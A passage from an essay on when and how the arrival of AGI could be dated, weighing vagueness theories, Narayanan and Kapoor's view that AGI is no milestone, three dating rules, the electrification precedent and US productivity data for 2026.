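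One way to make such a range more exact is supervaluationism, which Mahtani (2018) lists in *Vagueness* among the popular theories of vagueness. It treats a vague statement as true only if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. On this theory, if Astra meets some reasonable definitions of AGI and misses others, "Astra is AGI" is neither true nor false. The range starts when the first reasonable definition is met and ends when the last one is.

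In 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel wrote that questions about heaps are "badly put" if they require a yes or no. He suggested measuring how people use the word "heap", and replaced the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve. For AGI, a pollster could show the same people systems from different years and report which ones 10%, 50% and 90% of them call AGI. Respondents would have to judge all the systems at the same time, because standards rise. Sloan's GPT-3 researchers, for example, would have had lower standards in 2020 than they do now.

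### No milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think that a better way of finding the line would help. In May 2025 they argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI is the opposite of the atomic bomb. The scientists who built the bomb could be certain that they had succeeded, because it exploded, and it changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have neither property. Their argument has three main steps:

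1. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, such as mass unemployment or rapid growth.
2. These effects depend on much more than the AI. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. With electricity, computers and the internet, this took decades.
3. No test of a system on the day of its release can therefore show whether it will have these effects, so people can meaningfully call it AGI only afterwards.

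Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends not just on its abilities but also on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. The tasks covered by OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" also change over time. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks it can't yet do, and those become the valuable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay after OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model trained to search the web and use tools, which the economist Tyler Cowen and others had called AGI. They imagined a far more competent version with the same design. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program, but it couldn't learn a lasting skill from experience. They thought it might well satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks.

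The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor starts from their concession that an AI that improves AI research could have large effects inside a few companies, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. They doubt that this would lead to unlimited acceleration, but they say they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. They add that a system could reach AGI without being close to self-improvement, or the other way round. That is a good reason to watch for self-improvement separately, but it also means that at least one threshold of ability might matter as soon as an AI reaches it. Mathematics already provides an example of a fast effect, because no industry had to reorganise before a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

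Their second step also proves less than they want. If the effects of AGI take decades, a company's announcement is of little use to other businesses deciding what to do next year, but an event can have a date even if its consequences come much later.

### Three rules for dating an arrival afterwards

People who look back for a date can mean at least three things by it:

- **The model rule** picks the release of the earliest model that would have qualified as AGI once engineers added parts they built later.
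- **The system rule** picks the day on which a complete system that qualifies first existed.
- **The economic rule** picks the start of AI's first large effect on the economy.

Supporters of the integration argument who say AGI is already "latent" in today's models are using something like the model rule. The table shows all three rules applied to the same few years.

| Date | Event | Model rule | System rule | Economic rule |
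|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 comes out and gets plugins for using other software | possible, if later parts would have been enough | no, because it had no lasting memory and the plugins failed | no |
| Spring 2025 | o3 searches and uses tools as part of its reasoning | possible | only on a lenient definition | no |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 come out | possible | "minimum viable AGI", according to one forum author | no |
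| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra comes out | possible | yes for Forrester, no for ARC Prize | no |
| Third quarter of 2026 | US output per hour is 2.4% higher than a year before, by the revised estimate | | | no clear change |

The earliest date in the table has had well-known supporters for years. In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that decades later people would recognise the models of that time as the first true AGIs. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting".

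To defend 2023 under the model rule, someone would have to put GPT-4 into a modern harness and show that it can then do what an AGI should. Nobody seems to have done this, and the evidence from other models isn't encouraging. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, two weaker models played no better with a stronger model's harnesses. February 2026 is more plausible, since a harness took Opus 4.6 from complete failure to near-perfect play in one ARC-AGI-3 game, though not in another. Even the forum author who chose that month wondered whether the right date was the release of Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Code.

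The system rule dates AGI to 3 September 2026 for anyone who accepts Astra as AGI. It gives no date yet for someone who requires a system that can do most freelance projects to a professional standard, because even Claude Fable 5.2 managed fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The economic rule gives no date yet under anyone's definition.

Only the model rule and the economic rule require hindsight, because a date under the first depends on parts that engineers haven't built yet and a date under the second depends on years of statistics. If people agreed on a test beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet, they could date AGI's arrival under the system rule with no more delay than the test itself takes.

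### How an arrival can move backwards

The model rule has an odd consequence, which is easiest to see in symbols. Let r(m) be the release date of a model m, and b(h) the date on which engineers finished a harness h. Among all the pairs of model and harness that pass a chosen test:

model date = the earliest r(m)

system date = the earliest date by which both parts existed, that is, the smallest value of max(r(m), b(h))

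Suppose a model from February 2026 first passes in a harness that engineers finish in September 2026. The model date is February and the system date is September. In 2028 someone builds a better harness, and a model from March 2024 passes in it. The system date is still September 2026, because a complete system already existed then. The model date moves back almost two years, although nothing about 2024 has changed. Better harnesses can only make the model date earlier.

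GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without changing the model's weights. If the pass mark had been between the two scores, Sol would have failed at first, and the later score would have shown that it had been able to pass since its release.

The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a harness. Otherwise, even GPT-3 would pass if its harness forwarded every question to Astra. A sensible limit would allow general memory and tools but exclude other AI models and anything prepared for the test. People will disagree about borderline cases, such as the downloaded chess program, and how each is decided can change the date of AGI's arrival.

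It isn't absurd to revise the date when an ability first existed in a model's weights, since people can discover a hidden ability years later. But calling that date the arrival of AGI is misleading, because nobody in the example could have used the March model as an AGI in 2024.

### Forty years of electric motors

The economic rule has been applied to an older technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that the same had been true of electricity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) repeats most of the dates, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds the last two.

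| Year | Electricity's share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1881 | Edison opens his first generating stations |
| about 1890 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains why this took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Some owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept the shaft and belts, and were disappointed by the savings. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Factories could then be lighter, often on a single floor, with the machines in the order that production required. But this required a new building, and David, quoted in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), says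 it didn't pay to replace old plants that still worked.

Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright. The economic rule would therefore date the arrival of electric power to about 1919, some 38 years after Edison's stations opened. The same delay after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would put the arrival of AGI at about 2060, though the actual delay could be shorter because a company can install new software without putting up a new building. The rule can be far from what people normally mean by arrival, since hardly anyone would say that electric power arrived in 1919. By this rule the internet may never have arrived, because Narayanan and Kapoor note that it barely affected economic growth.

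Electrification is also a good precedent for the integration argument. The motor worked decades before factories made good use of it, and much of what was missing was outside the motor, including suitable factory designs. But electricity also became much cheaper and more reliable in the meantime, so factory design wasn't the only obstacle.

Even with hindsight, it's hard to say how much of the productivity surge was due to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this pushed factories to hire more carefully and use workers better, and that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. They also say later economists have often overlooked the surge.

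### What American productivity figures can show

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported how much more American businesses outside farming produced per hour in the third quarter than a year before. That preliminary figure, a rise of 2.1%, is unremarkable. In December the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave these comparisons, along with a new figure for the same year:

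| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026, November estimate | 2.1% |
| the same, December estimate | 2.4% |

The revision alone moved the latest year from slightly below the average since 1947 to slightly above it. The third-quarter estimate rose more, from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. That is the highest since the third quarter of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so one very good quarter is poor evidence of AGI.

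A real effect of AI could easily be too small to recognise. Suppose AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 2% of all working hours. Businesses would save 1% of their hours, and output per hour would rise by about 1%. If this happened within a year, it would be a large change for the people who do those tasks. But a 1% rise is only slightly more than the difference between the average growth rates before and after 2019, which can have many other causes.

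The statistics can also miss progress or record it late. David points out that companies adopting a new technology spend time and money on learning and on failed experiments, which lowers measured productivity at first. Some benefits never appear in the figures. When airlines began taking telephone bookings 24 hours a day, customers were better off, but measured output didn't reflect it. The same would be true of a chatbot that gives good answers at midnight. Low growth over the next few years would therefore not rule out that AGI had arrived.

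High productivity growth would not show that AGI has arrived, because many narrow tools could raise productivity as much as one general system. How widely the gains spread might be a better clue. In the 1920s, when factories were electrifying, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, as one would expect from a technology useful almost everywhere. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American manufacturing fell by 0.1%. If growth rose to 4% or 5% a year across most industries and stayed there, it would be hard to deny that something like electrification was happening again. But economists would need several years of figures to tell this from an ordinary boom, and they would still have to work out how much of it was due to AI.
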